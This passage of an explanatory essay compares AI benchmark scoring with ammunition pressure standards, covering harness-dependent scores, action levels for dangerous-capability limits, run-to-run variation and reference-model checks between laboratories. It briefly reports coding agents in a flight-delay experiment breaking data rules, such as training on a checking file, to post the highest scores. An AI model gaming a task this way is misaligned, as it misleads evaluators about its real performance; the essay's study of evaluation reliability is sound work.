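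A benchmark called SecEval produced a similar false reading for GPT-5.4. Its harness limited each reply to five tokens, but the service that supplied the model accepted no limit below 16, so every request failed. The harness graded the error messages as answers. A few contained the right letter by accident, so the model scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. A score of 0.3% is low enough to raise suspicion, but the same error in a tenth of the requests might go unnoticed.

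### Ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks

The SecEval case comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a September 2026 audit by Berriche, Shalby and colleagues. They tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in all. Two were proprietary (GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6), four were general models with downloadable weights, and four were specialised in cybersecurity. They use "pipeline" to mean the harness and all its settings.

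The researchers first tried to reconstruct each benchmark's original pipeline from its documentation and released code. They checked nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks, 72 in total. The documentation left 36 undefined, another eight contradicted the code or had no consistent code behind them, and only 28 matched. CyberMetric's paper, for example, specifies a sampling temperature of 1.0, but its script sets no temperature, so the software's default applies. The two versions gave Primus-Merged, a small model, scores 40 points apart, and 274 of its 500 answers changed between right and wrong.

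That experiment required new replies from the model. For other settings, the researchers could rescore the same replies, like measuring one shot with two instruments. The largest difference between extraction rules came from RedSage-Bench, which applies three rules to the same output without naming one as the official score. Exact match requires the whole reply to equal the reference answer, while prefix match requires only that the reply begin with it, so "B, because the port is open" would count as B. The same replies from Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match.

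How a setup treats unreadable answers can matter even more. In one CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 gave 1,000 replies, and the extraction rule extracted an answer from only two, both correct. The original pipeline left the other 998 out of the total and reported 100%, while counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

The difference between scoring methods for multiple-choice questions is closer to the difference between CUP and psi. In generative scoring, the model writes a reply and the harness extracts the answer. In log-probability scoring, the model writes nothing, and the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Both methods are established, but they rank two models in opposite orders on RedSage-Bench.

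| Model | Generative scoring | Log-probability scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Changing the method raises Gemma-4's score by 40.9 points and lowers Qwen3.6's by 26.7, so Qwen3.6 goes from leading by 40.2 points to trailing by 27.4. As with the .284 and .270 Winchester, no correction based only on the score can convert scores from one method to the other, because the effect depends on the model.

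These are the extreme cases. Among the eight models that each comparison affected, the median gap was 1.3 points between extraction rules and 2.8 points between scoring methods. Most models would therefore usually get similar scores either way. But neighbours on a leaderboard are often two or three points apart, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether a model is one of the extreme cases.

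Berriche and colleagues then ran every benchmark through one standardised pipeline. It applied the same generation rules wherever the benchmark allowed, counted unreadable answers as wrong and used a second language model to extract and grade the answers. The average score rose on all eight benchmarks, by 1.3 points on CTI-Bench and by 32.9 on CyberMetric. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, all four specialised models fell by between three and seven places. A buyer who had chosen one of them for its original rank might have been paying for output that happened to suit the original extraction rule.

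The standardised scores aren't necessarily the true ones. The researchers describe their harness as a diagnostic tool and identify four choices they could defensibly have made differently, including the scoring method and the treatment of unreadable answers. They also partly reconstructed the original scores. SecBench, for example, came without a prompt, so they wrote one. Their results are strong evidence that the pipeline can change a ranking, but weaker evidence about which ranking is right. The audit also covers only cybersecurity, and its models date from spring 2026 or earlier. Stronger models may follow answer formats more reliably, which would reduce extraction errors, but evaluators would still have to decide how to count partial credit and whether to score written answers or probabilities.

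### A unit that names its method

AI benchmark scores could carry a short, versioned label that identifies the test method, as "CUP" does for pressure readings. SAAMI allows that unit only for readings obtained with the crushers, tarage tables and methods in its standard. Gemma-4's two results might be written as "86.6% RedSage-logprob-1" and "45.7% RedSage-generative-1", with each label referring to a public record of the harness and its settings. The harness that Berriche and colleagues released already saves most of what that record needs, including the token budget, scoring rule, model, grader and date of the run.

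The label should be harder to misread than "psi" or "accuracy" alone. The benchmark's name is not enough either, as the two RedSage-Bench scores show.

If every small change required a new label, hardly any two scores would share one, and the labels would be useless. The label CUP covers readings from different laboratories, barrels and operators. An AI label could likewise cover all runs whose continuous settings, such as memory and time, stay within tolerance. A change to a discrete setting, such as the extraction rule or the treatment of unreadable answers, would require a new label unless the maintainers had shown that it made no difference to scores.

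Some labels would convert exactly. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both ask models to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. CTI-Bench reports the average error, so a lower number is better, while AthenaBench turns the error into a percentage:

score = max(0, 1 − error / 7.7) × 100

An average error of 1.54 becomes 80%. If both benchmarks treat unreadable answers the same way, this is no harder than converting inches to millimetres. But the conversion needs the constant 7.7, which appears only in a configuration file, so a reader of AthenaBench's paper could not do it. The record behind a label should include such constants.

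A sceptic could object that labels identify the disagreement without resolving it. Someone choosing between Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 still has two results that favour different models. A label also doesn't fix a faulty test. GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% would be just as worthless if it were labelled "five-token limit". A developer could also test its model under several labels and advertise the best result.

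A label alone would achieve little beyond preventing false comparisons, such as the 62,500 psi for the 7.62×39. SAAMI also publishes a separate limit for each unit, so a manufacturer with either instrument can decide whether a load is acceptable without converting. An AI standard could similarly state any required score under a particular label and rank only models whose scores share a label. A company could advertise its score under another label but would have to report the required one as well.

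AI laboratories have an advantage over ammunition makers because they can store a model's replies and easily score them again under a different extraction rule, whereas a fired cartridge can't be measured again with a different instrument. If laboratories keep the replies, anyone with access to them can resolve many disagreements about grading by calculating both scores. A change of prompt or temperature still requires a new run.

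Someone still has to choose the preferred method. SAAMI has chosen the transducer. Newer cartridges such as the 6.5 Creedmoor have a pressure limit only in psi, while a few old ones, such as the .30-40 Krag, have one only in CUP. AI evaluation has no equivalent of the hydraulic gauge for measuring ability, so an AI standards body would have to base its choice on how people will use the model. For a security assistant that writes answers to its users, generative scoring is the natural choice, and the extraction rule should accept any answer that a user would understand.

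## Sampling limits for pressure and for scores

Two cartridges from one lot rarely produce the same pressure, and two runs of one AI agent rarely get the same score, even when every laboratory uses the same instrument. Anyone who sets a limit on an average therefore has to decide how far a small sample's average may be from the true average. SAAMI publishes a rule for this, with a worked example using ten rounds. The same arithmetic can turn a limit on a dangerous AI ability into a pass mark for a test, but some of its assumptions suit cartridges better than test questions.

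### The limits for a 50,000 psi cartridge

The Maximum Average Pressure (MAP) limits an average, not a single shot. If a lot's true mean is exactly at the limit, about half of its cartridges exceed it. SAAMI therefore needs a figure for how much single shots vary. It uses a coefficient of variation of 4%, which means that the standard deviation, the typical distance of a shot from the mean, is 4% of the MAP. For a MAP of 50,000 psi:

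standard deviation = 0.04 × 50,000 = 2,000 psi

An average of ten shots varies less than a single shot, because high and low readings partly cancel. The standard error is the expected spread of that average over repeated samples of ten:

standard error = 2,000 / √10 ≈ 633 psi

Suppose a manufacturer fires ten rounds from a new lot and they average exactly 50,000 psi. Those ten may happen to be weaker than the rest, so the lot's true mean could be higher. SAAMI allows for this by adding two standard errors, and calls the result the Maximum Probable Lot Mean:

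50,000 + 2 × 633 = 51,266 psi, or 51,300 after rounding

If the true mean were at that limit, ten rounds would average 50,000 psi or less only about 2.5% of the time. SAAMI expresses this as a 97.5% probability that the true mean does not exceed the limit.

Another laboratory may later test ten more rounds from the same lot and happen to get strong ones. For that case SAAMI adds three more standard errors, which gives the Maximum Probable Sample Mean:

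51,266 + 3 × 633 = 53,165 psi, or 53,200 after rounding

This figure is only for checking ammunition after manufacture, and SAAMI does not intend manufacturers to load up to it. A laboratory that measures an average of 52,500 psi has not shown that the manufacturer ignored the MAP, because an unlucky sample from an acceptable lot could give the same result.

SAAMI also limits the range, the difference between the highest and lowest of the ten readings. To set the limit, it multiplies the standard deviation by 5.16, a constant from a statistical table, to get 10,320 psi, and rounds down to 10,300. Samples of ten from a normal distribution stay within that limit 99% of the time. A lot that averages a safe 48,000 psi would still fail if one round measured 42,000 and another 53,000.

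One probability in the standard doesn't match the standard's arithmetic. SAAMI's diagram gives a 1% chance that a later sample averages more than 53,200 psi when the lot's true mean is 51,300. That limit is three standard errors above the mean, and only about 0.13% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. A true 1% limit would be 2.33 standard errors above the mean, or about 52,700 psi. SAAMI may have meant to allow for uncertainty in the standard deviation. The t-distribution does this and gives about 0.7% for ten shots, but SAAMI's calculation treats the 4% as known. The limit is usable either way, but the difference matters when interpreting a failure. A borderline lot would fail once in 100 tests on SAAMI's figure and once in about 740 on the normal distribution.

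SAAMI based its assumed standard deviation of 4% on cartridges at the 50,000 psi level and applies it at every other level too. The .44-40 Winchester, with a limit of 11,000 psi, therefore has an assumed standard deviation of 440 psi. Because every limit follows from the MAP by a published formula, readers can check the tables. The 7.62×39 is listed with a lot mean of 51,800 CUP, but every other cartridge with a limit of 50,000 CUP has 51,300, so the 51,800 is almost certainly a misprint.

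### An action level for a dangerous capability

Suppose an AI developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 20% of a certain kind of task, such as breaking into computer networks. The limit applies to the true solve rate, the share of all such tasks that the model would solve under a fixed harness, but the developer can only measure the share the model solves in a test. SAAMI starts from a permitted sample average and calculates how high the true mean might be. The developer instead has to start from the limit on the true rate and calculate an action level, the highest test score that still gives enough assurance that the true rate is below the limit.

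Each test item is either solved or not, so the standard error depends on the solve rate p and the number of items n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model's true solve rate is at the 20% limit, its score on a 100-item test has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The action level is two standard errors below the limit, or 12%. A model with a true rate of 20% would score 12% or lower only about 2.5% of the time, so a score of 12% gives about 97.5% assurance that the true rate is below 20%. With 400 items, the standard error halves and the action level rises to 16%.

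| Items | Standard error at 20% | Action level | Chance that a model with a true rate of 15% exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 4% | 91% |
| 100 | 4 points | 12% | 75% |
| 400 | 2 points | 16% | 26% |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 18% | Under 0.1% |

This rule is strict for small tests. A model with a true rate of 15% is below the limit, yet it would exceed the action level in three out of four tests with 100 items. Exceeding the level means only that the test has not ruled out the dangerous ability. The developer can then either add the safeguards or run a larger test.

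A weaker rule would require safeguards only if the score were significantly above 20%. A developer could then release a model without safeguards if it scored 27% on 100 items or 32% on 25 items, so testing less would let it release higher-scoring models. Under the action level, by contrast, a developer who wants to show that a model is safe benefits from writing more items.

SAAMI's separate limit for later samples also has a counterpart in AI evaluation. If an outside laboratory tests the same model on 100 fresh items, the standard error at the 20% limit is 4 percentage points, so three standard errors above the limit is 32%. A result of 25% would be a good reason to test more but would not refute the developer's claim that the true rate is below 20%, whereas a result above 32% would be strong evidence against it.

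The calculation assumes that the items are a random sample of the tasks the limit covers, that the model attempts each one once, that the grader makes no mistakes, and that the harness brings out the model's best performance. The developer must also fix the number of items in advance and report the first result. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% has a 2.5% chance of passing one test, but a developer who ran ten independent tests and reported the best would have a 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22% chance of passing.

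The items must be independent too, and benchmark authors often write several variants of one problem. If a model that solves one variant tends to solve the others, 100 items contain less information than 100 separate problems. For groups of m items whose results have a correlation of r, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The standard error rises from 4 points to 6.9, and the action level falls from 12% to about 6%.

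### Variation between identical runs

The standard error above covers both the choice of items and the effect of chance on a single attempt at each. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured only the effect of chance. They tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperature settings and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Many papers report a gain of two or three points as progress based on a single run of each task, but chance alone could produce a gain of that size.

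Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Rounding in the hardware and the way a server groups requests can still change a token, and one changed token affects everything the agent writes after it. In one task, two runs at temperature zero produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning, but then the agent planned to "search" for a piece of code in the first run and to "check" the source in the second. It went on to look in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place in the first run, while in the second it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

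To compare two agents, evaluators need enough runs for the difference to stand out from this variation. The numbers that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend follow from a standard formula, where s is the standard deviation between runs, d is the smallest difference worth detecting and n is the number of runs of each agent:

n = 15.7 × s² / d²

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. SAAMI can ask for ten rounds because rifle cartridges are cheap. The most expensive run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 cost $9,600, and 36 runs at that price would cost about $346,000 for one agent.

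The three models in that study are much weaker than today's best agents, but newer ones vary as well. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, much like firing many rounds from one lot. The task was to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and they scored each result by the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that ranking the agents reliably would take between 39 and 113 runs of each.

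A few runs are enough to rank agents when their scores differ widely. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, eight agents each attempted every task three times. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only close neighbours in the middle of the ranking changed places, although the leader's score varied from 32.7% to 40.2%.

### A fixed benchmark and the wider population

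Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty about a model's score on those particular questions, but it doesn't show how the model would do on others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-3, formalizes this distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on all questions similar to those in the set.

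Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have very different standard errors. Suppose two models each average 20% on a benchmark of 100 items. Model A always solves the same 20 items and never the other 80. Model B has a 20% chance of solving each item. Model A scores 20% on every run, so its benchmark accuracy has a standard error of zero. But a different set of 100 items might have contained 15 or 25 that it could solve, so its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. Model B's standard error is 4 points for both measures.

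In general, if the model makes k attempts at each of n items, the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: W / (n × k)

generalized accuracy: B / n + W / (n × k)

Here B is the variance between items in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same item. More attempts reduce only the part that contains W. If both models made ten attempts at each item, Model B's standard error would fall to about 1.3 points and its action level would rise from 12% to 17.5%. Model A's action level would still be 12%, because its repeated attempts add no new information. A limit on a dangerous ability applies to tasks outside the test, so it needs generalized accuracy, and a developer can't use more runs of the old items in place of new ones.

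In the agent study, for example, one combination averaged 34.4% on the 500 tasks. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points with the tasks fixed, and would have had one of about 2.1 if every run had used a new random set of tasks. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, about half of the variance in a single-run score on new tasks would have come from inconsistency on the same task and the rest from differences between tasks.

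Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 leading models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. A leaderboard can therefore correctly show that one model did better on its questions, even though a buyer with other questions has no good reason to prefer that model.

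The report also uses a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods, but it needs more assumptions about the data, only some of which evaluators can check. None of the methods can correct for a benchmark whose questions do not resemble the questions people care about.

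### Test items are not rounds from a lot

SAAMI can let any ten rounds represent a lot because the manufacturer made them all under the same conditions. Benchmark items differ far more. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had varying results on the other 16. Replacing a few of those 16 with stable ones would change both the average and its spread. Benchmark authors can't easily balance the items by judgement. NIST found that the difficulty question writers had assigned to a set of hard science questions was only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for models.

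Authors also rarely choose items at random. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions that are easy for people. They kept a question as a starting point only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes scores lower than on a random sample of easy questions. The same practice would be dangerous in a test for a harmful ability, because choosing hard items makes a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. A standard should therefore define the population of tasks first, have authors write a large pool to that definition, and draw the test items from the pool at random.

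The spread of a score also depends on the score itself. SAAMI's standard deviation is always 4% of the MAP, but no fixed percentage applies to pass-or-fail results. With 100 items, the standard error is 2.2 points at a solve rate of 5%, 5 points at 50% and 2.2 points again at 95%. As a share of the score, it falls from 44% to 10% and then to about 2%. Scores that are not simple passes and failures can behave similarly. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeated runs of many agent configurations on four scientific tasks and found systematically less variation in configurations with higher scores.

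Calculating the standard error from the measured score can badly understate the uncertainty when the score is near zero. If a model solves none of 20 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true solve rate of 10% would solve none of 20 about 12% of the time. The action level avoids this problem because it uses the standard error at the limit of 20%, whatever the model scores.

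SAAMI treats its 4% spread as known, but a new AI model has no production history from which to estimate one. The standard deviations in *Accelerate Bench* range from about 0.6 to 3.9 points, but three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, and eight agents with the same true spread could produce that range by chance. Benchmark size also matters. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical training runs of one model. Their scores varied by 1.5 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks, and the paper attributes most of this variation to the evaluation rather than the training.

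Estimating the spread from only a few runs widens the margin of error. Suppose three runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If that figure were known from long experience, the margin of error on their average would be about 1.7 points. If it is estimated from those three runs alone, the t-distribution gives a margin of 3.7 points. Benchmark maintainers could narrow the margin by pooling repeated runs from many models and publishing a typical standard deviation, as SAAMI does with its 4%. They would need to check that figure against new models and report it separately for different score ranges. The action level for single attempts at independent pass-or-fail items doesn't need such a figure, because the solve rate determines the spread.

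### Limits on spread and model consistency

Under SAAMI's range limit, a lot is rejected if its cartridges vary too much, even if their average is acceptable. An average AI score also hides variation. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a group at Princeton University points out that two models with equal accuracy can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, so its users can learn to avoid them or have a person do them, while the other may fail different tasks on each run, so its users can't predict which tasks it will fail. The group asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report the variance for each task. In an example from NIST's own analysis, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid, but their answers to the same question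 were more consistent on the table problems.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of this kind, which they call outcome consistency. For each task, the evaluator finds the share of runs that succeed, p, and calculates

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The result is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if half of them succeed. With five runs, a task that the agent solves four times scores 0.36 and one that it solves three times scores 0.04. The evaluator then averages these scores over all tasks. An agent that fails every task has perfect consistency, just as a cartridge lot that is uniformly weak meets SAAMI's range limit, so both measures need a separate requirement for the average.

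Both measures also depend on the sample size. The range of 20 shots is usually wider than the range of ten, which is why SAAMI's constant of 5.16 applies only to samples of ten. Outcome consistency, by contrast, tends to fall as runs are added. A task on which the agent has an even chance should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five results can't split evenly. With 20 runs the average would be 0.05. A standard would have to fix the number of runs, or an agent could look more consistent because its developer ran it fewer times.

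Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but outcome consistency stayed low, and even the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and one benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, but the results show that people writing a standard can't assume a more accurate model will be more consistent.

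*Humanity's First Exam* applies a stricter test to newer models. Its 544 questions form families of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers correctly across the variants and across repeated tries. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model could succeed at least once in four tries. This figure exceeded the strict score by between 7.6 points for the most reliable model and 80.1 points for the least reliable. Because the researchers selected questions that models had got wrong, the strict scores can be used to compare models but not to estimate their reliability on everyday questions.

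A score that requires every answer to be right depends heavily on the number of answers, and means little without that number. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row right 61% of the time.

A limit on spread could also help to detect cheating. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on a file that the agent should have used only for checking. Those ten included the seven highest scores, the best of which was 0.829. The best run that followed the rules reached 0.770. SAAMI's multiplier of 5.16, with the typical standard deviation of 0.0107, would allow a range of about 0.055 among ten runs. Any sample that combined the top run with nine runs that followed the rules would exceed that limit, giving the evaluator a reason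 to check the code. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka instead checked the code of every run, which is safer because a small violation might not push the range past the limit.

For a dangerous ability, an acceptable average can be misleading if the model is inconsistent. In the agent study, one combination solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. A company that lets an agent work unsupervised should look at the lowest of these figures, but a criminal who can retry after a failure benefits from the highest. Suppose a model scores 12%, which meets the action level for 100 items. If it always solves the same 12% of tasks, further attempts add nothing. If each attempt at any task has an independent 12% chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts at each task can expect to solve 1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 72% of the tasks. A limit of 20% should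 therefore specify the number of attempts, and the test should allow as many as a determined attacker could make.

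## Reference ammunition, reference models and comparisons between laboratories

Firing more rounds reduces the effect of chance on an average but doesn't remove a bias in the equipment. If a worn barrel makes every shot read 4,000 psi low, the average of a thousand shots will be 4,000 psi low too. Ammunition makers look for such a bias by firing reference ammunition, cartridges whose average pressure and velocity several laboratories have already measured. Each AI laboratory could do the same by running a reference model with frozen weights through its own harness.

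### Correcting a pressure reading

SAAMI recommends firing at least ten reference rounds at a time. Each laboratory decides how often to do this, taking into account how long its barrels usually last. It compares the average pressure and velocity of the ten rounds with the assessed values, the official figures for that lot. Each assessed value has inclusion limits on either side, at 3,500 psi for pressure (or 3,500 CUP with a copper crusher) and 50 feet per second for velocity. If an average is inside its limits, the laboratory may correct its readings or leave them alone. If an average is outside, the laboratory must correct them:

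correction = assessed value − observed average

Suppose a lot of .223 Remington reference ammunition has assessed values of 53,000 psi and 3,200 feet per second. A laboratory fires ten rounds, which average 49,000 psi and 3,185 feet per second. The velocity is only 15 feet per second low, so correcting it is optional. The pressure is below the lower limit of 49,500 psi, so the laboratory has to add the 4,000 psi difference to its pressure readings. It then tests a new production lot, which averages 52,000 psi on the same equipment. The laboratory would have accepted the lot at that pressure, but the corrected figure is 56,000 psi, which is 1,000 psi above the cartridge's Maximum Average Pressure.

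The inclusion limits create a sudden jump in the correction. A laboratory that reads 3,400 psi low may report its results uncorrected, while one that reads 3,600 psi low must add the full 3,600. Two laboratories with nearly identical equipment could therefore report figures 3,400 psi apart for the same ammunition.

There is still good reason to ignore small differences, because the correction comes from a sample and has its own error. On SAAMI's assumptions, the average of ten shots at 50,000 psi has a standard error of about 630 psi. A corrected result combines two such averages, one from the reference rounds and one from the ammunition under test, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 890 psi. If the equipment's real bias were only 300 psi, the correction would usually add more error than it removed.

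### Where the assessed value comes from

Nobody knows the true average pressure of a lot, so the assessed value is a consensus of the laboratories that test it. SAAMI warns that reference ammunition cannot guarantee absolute accuracy and shows only how one laboratory's equipment compares with the average for SAAMI members' equipment. If every laboratory's equipment reads 2,000 psi low, the assessed value will be 2,000 psi low too.

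The pressure and velocity of a stored lot drift slowly, so the members reassess it from time to time. Each laboratory keeps its cartridges at about 70 °F (21 °C) and 60% relative humidity for 72 hours, fires ten in one day and sends the averages to SAAMI's Technical Office. The office averages these results with the two previous assessments. It then discards any pressures more than 3,500 psi or CUP from their average and any velocities more than 50 feet per second from theirs, and recalculates. The recalculated average becomes the new assessed value.

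SAAMI's example of such a report, dated May 2015, covers a lot of .30 Carbine that nine laboratories tested with copper crushers. Their average pressures ranged from 32,800 to 41,200 CUP. Together with the two previous assessments, 35,600 and 35,000, they gave a first overall average of 36,100. Only the 41,200 reading differed from that by more than 3,500, and without it the average fell to 35,600. The laboratory that reported 41,200 had measured a velocity of 2,015 feet per second, exactly the group average. Higher pressure normally makes a bullet faster, so the error was probably in the pressure measurement, not the cartridges. The rules require dropping only the pressure in such a case and keeping the velocity.

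The eight remaining laboratories also disagreed far more than their reported shot-to-shot variation can explain. That variation would give their averages a standard deviation of about 450 CUP, but the actual figure was about 2,000. Most of the disagreement must therefore have come from differences between the laboratories, such as their barrels and operators, even though they all fired the same lot with the same type of instrument. The inclusion limits are labelled "99.95%", presumably the share of results they should contain, but with a standard deviation of 2,000 CUP about one result in twelve would fall outside them. AI laboratories that publish only their own run-to-run variation leave differences between laboratories out of their margins of error.

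Each lot of reference ammunition eventually runs out. One member company is responsible for producing each type, and SAAMI recommends a five-year supply. The company tests a new lot with as many barrels and transducers as practicable, so that the results include the routine variation between them. It reports the results for each combination separately and announces a tentative assessment based on them. It also sends between 20 and 50 rounds to every member of a testing group that can fire the cartridge, and those laboratories report their own results to the Technical Office. A laboratory that needs more reference rounds than it can order may make a secondary lot from ordinary boxes with a single lot number, as long as the bullet weight, velocity and pressure are close to the original's.

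### NATO's yearly exchange

NATO's regional test centres compare their results every year under the AEP-97 manual. In 2011, NATO listed two centres, in Independence, Missouri, and Pendine, Wales. The centres exchange 640 cartridges, and each fires them with its own barrels and transducers. If the results differ and nobody can explain why, the centres investigate.

Because each centre uses its own equipment, the exchange tests everything that could affect a real approval test. If the centres shared a barrel, they wouldn't discover that one of their own was worn. A difference in the results doesn't reveal its cause, but the centres could find it by swapping one part at a time, such as a transducer, and firing again.

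A laboratory that follows SAAMI's procedure can add 4,000 psi to its readings without learning why they were low. The NATO exchange requires the centres to look for the cause. The NATO rule is better for AI evaluation, where the cause is often a setting that someone can change in a minute.

### A reference model with frozen weights

A model with downloadable weights is the natural choice for a reference model, because every laboratory can keep the same file. Each can confirm that the file has not changed by using a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. A model available only through a company's online service is less suitable, because the company may alter it. Each laboratory would run the reference model several times on an agreed benchmark, using its own harness and machines. A coordinating body would then publish how far each laboratory's score was from the group average.

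Unlike a box of reference cartridges, a reference model can be copied perfectly, doesn't age and isn't used up by tests. But its score can still drift because the software and hardware that run it change, so the laboratories would need to repeat the comparison after a major update.

Reference models would become obsolete as other models improve. A model that solves 2% of a hard benchmark is of little use for checking a harness, because a fault that halved its score would lower it by only one percentage point. A model that solves 99% is also a poor choice, because a grader that is too generous could raise its score by at most one point. The laboratories should replace a reference model before its score gets close to 0% or 100%. They would also need to run the old and new models side by side at least once, so that nobody mistakes a difference between the models' scores for a change in a harness.

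Run-to-run variation determines how large a difference should prompt an investigation. If two laboratories each run the reference model k times, and single runs have a standard deviation of s, then

standard error of the difference = s × √(2 / k)

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and five runs each, the standard error of the difference is 0.95 points. A difference of more than two standard errors, or about 1.9 points, would be worth investigating.

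### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have already run similar exercises. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science dates from 2024, and its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article by the UK's AI Security Institute. The network held joint tests in November 2024 and published two more exercises in February and July 2025.

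The first exercise came closest to a reference-model comparison. The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had released, and according to NIST they ran it on two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. They documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results, and they debugged the code together. The first finding reported by Singapore's AI safety institute is that small differences in method can have a large impact. The findings concern the testing process, not the model's scores. They are a good argument for controlling harness settings, but anyone writing a standard would need to know by how many points each difference changes a score.

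The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Its purpose, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), was to build a shared, better way to test models across many languages. Translation adds a source of disagreement to such tests because it changes the prompt, so a lower score in Korean than in English may come from the model or from the translation.

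The third exercise tested agents in two parts. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), one part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and three of the members ran the other, which covered cybersecurity. In the safety tests, the agents passed about 40% of the time in English, slightly more often than in the other languages overall. UK AISI reports that the highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Pass rates had reached about 99% in the earlier exercise, which used conversations instead of agent tasks.

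That drop may mean that models are less safe when they act as agents, but the two exercises also differed in their models, topics and amounts of data, as UK AISI acknowledges. If both exercises had included the same frozen model, and it had scored 99% in conversation and 57% as an agent, the institutes would have known that the choice of models did not cause the drop. The third exercise also examined the quality of the judge models that graded the agents. This matters because a judge model that reads one language badly can produce a difference between languages even if the agents behave the same in both.

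In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice. It covers comparability between evaluations, including the settings for generating replies and the criteria for scoring them. Agreeing on these settings should prevent many differences in results, and laboratories could then test a reference model to measure the disagreement that remains.

### Eighteen comparisons in the dQwen3.5 paper

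A research group can check its harness on its own by rerunning models whose scores other groups have published. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) did this in *dQwen3.5* before presenting a family of diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, whereas most language models write from left to right. The researchers retested four existing diffusion models and compared 18 scores with the published ones. The median difference was about two points, but two differences were about 13 points.

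One of the large gaps was on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model | Published score | Score from Xue and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Coder-7B | 66.5% | 65.9% | −0.7 |
| LLaDA-8B | 35.4% | 33.5% | −1.9 |
| CoDA | 29.3% | 25.0% | −4.3 |
| Dream-7B | 57.9% | 44.5% | −13.4 |

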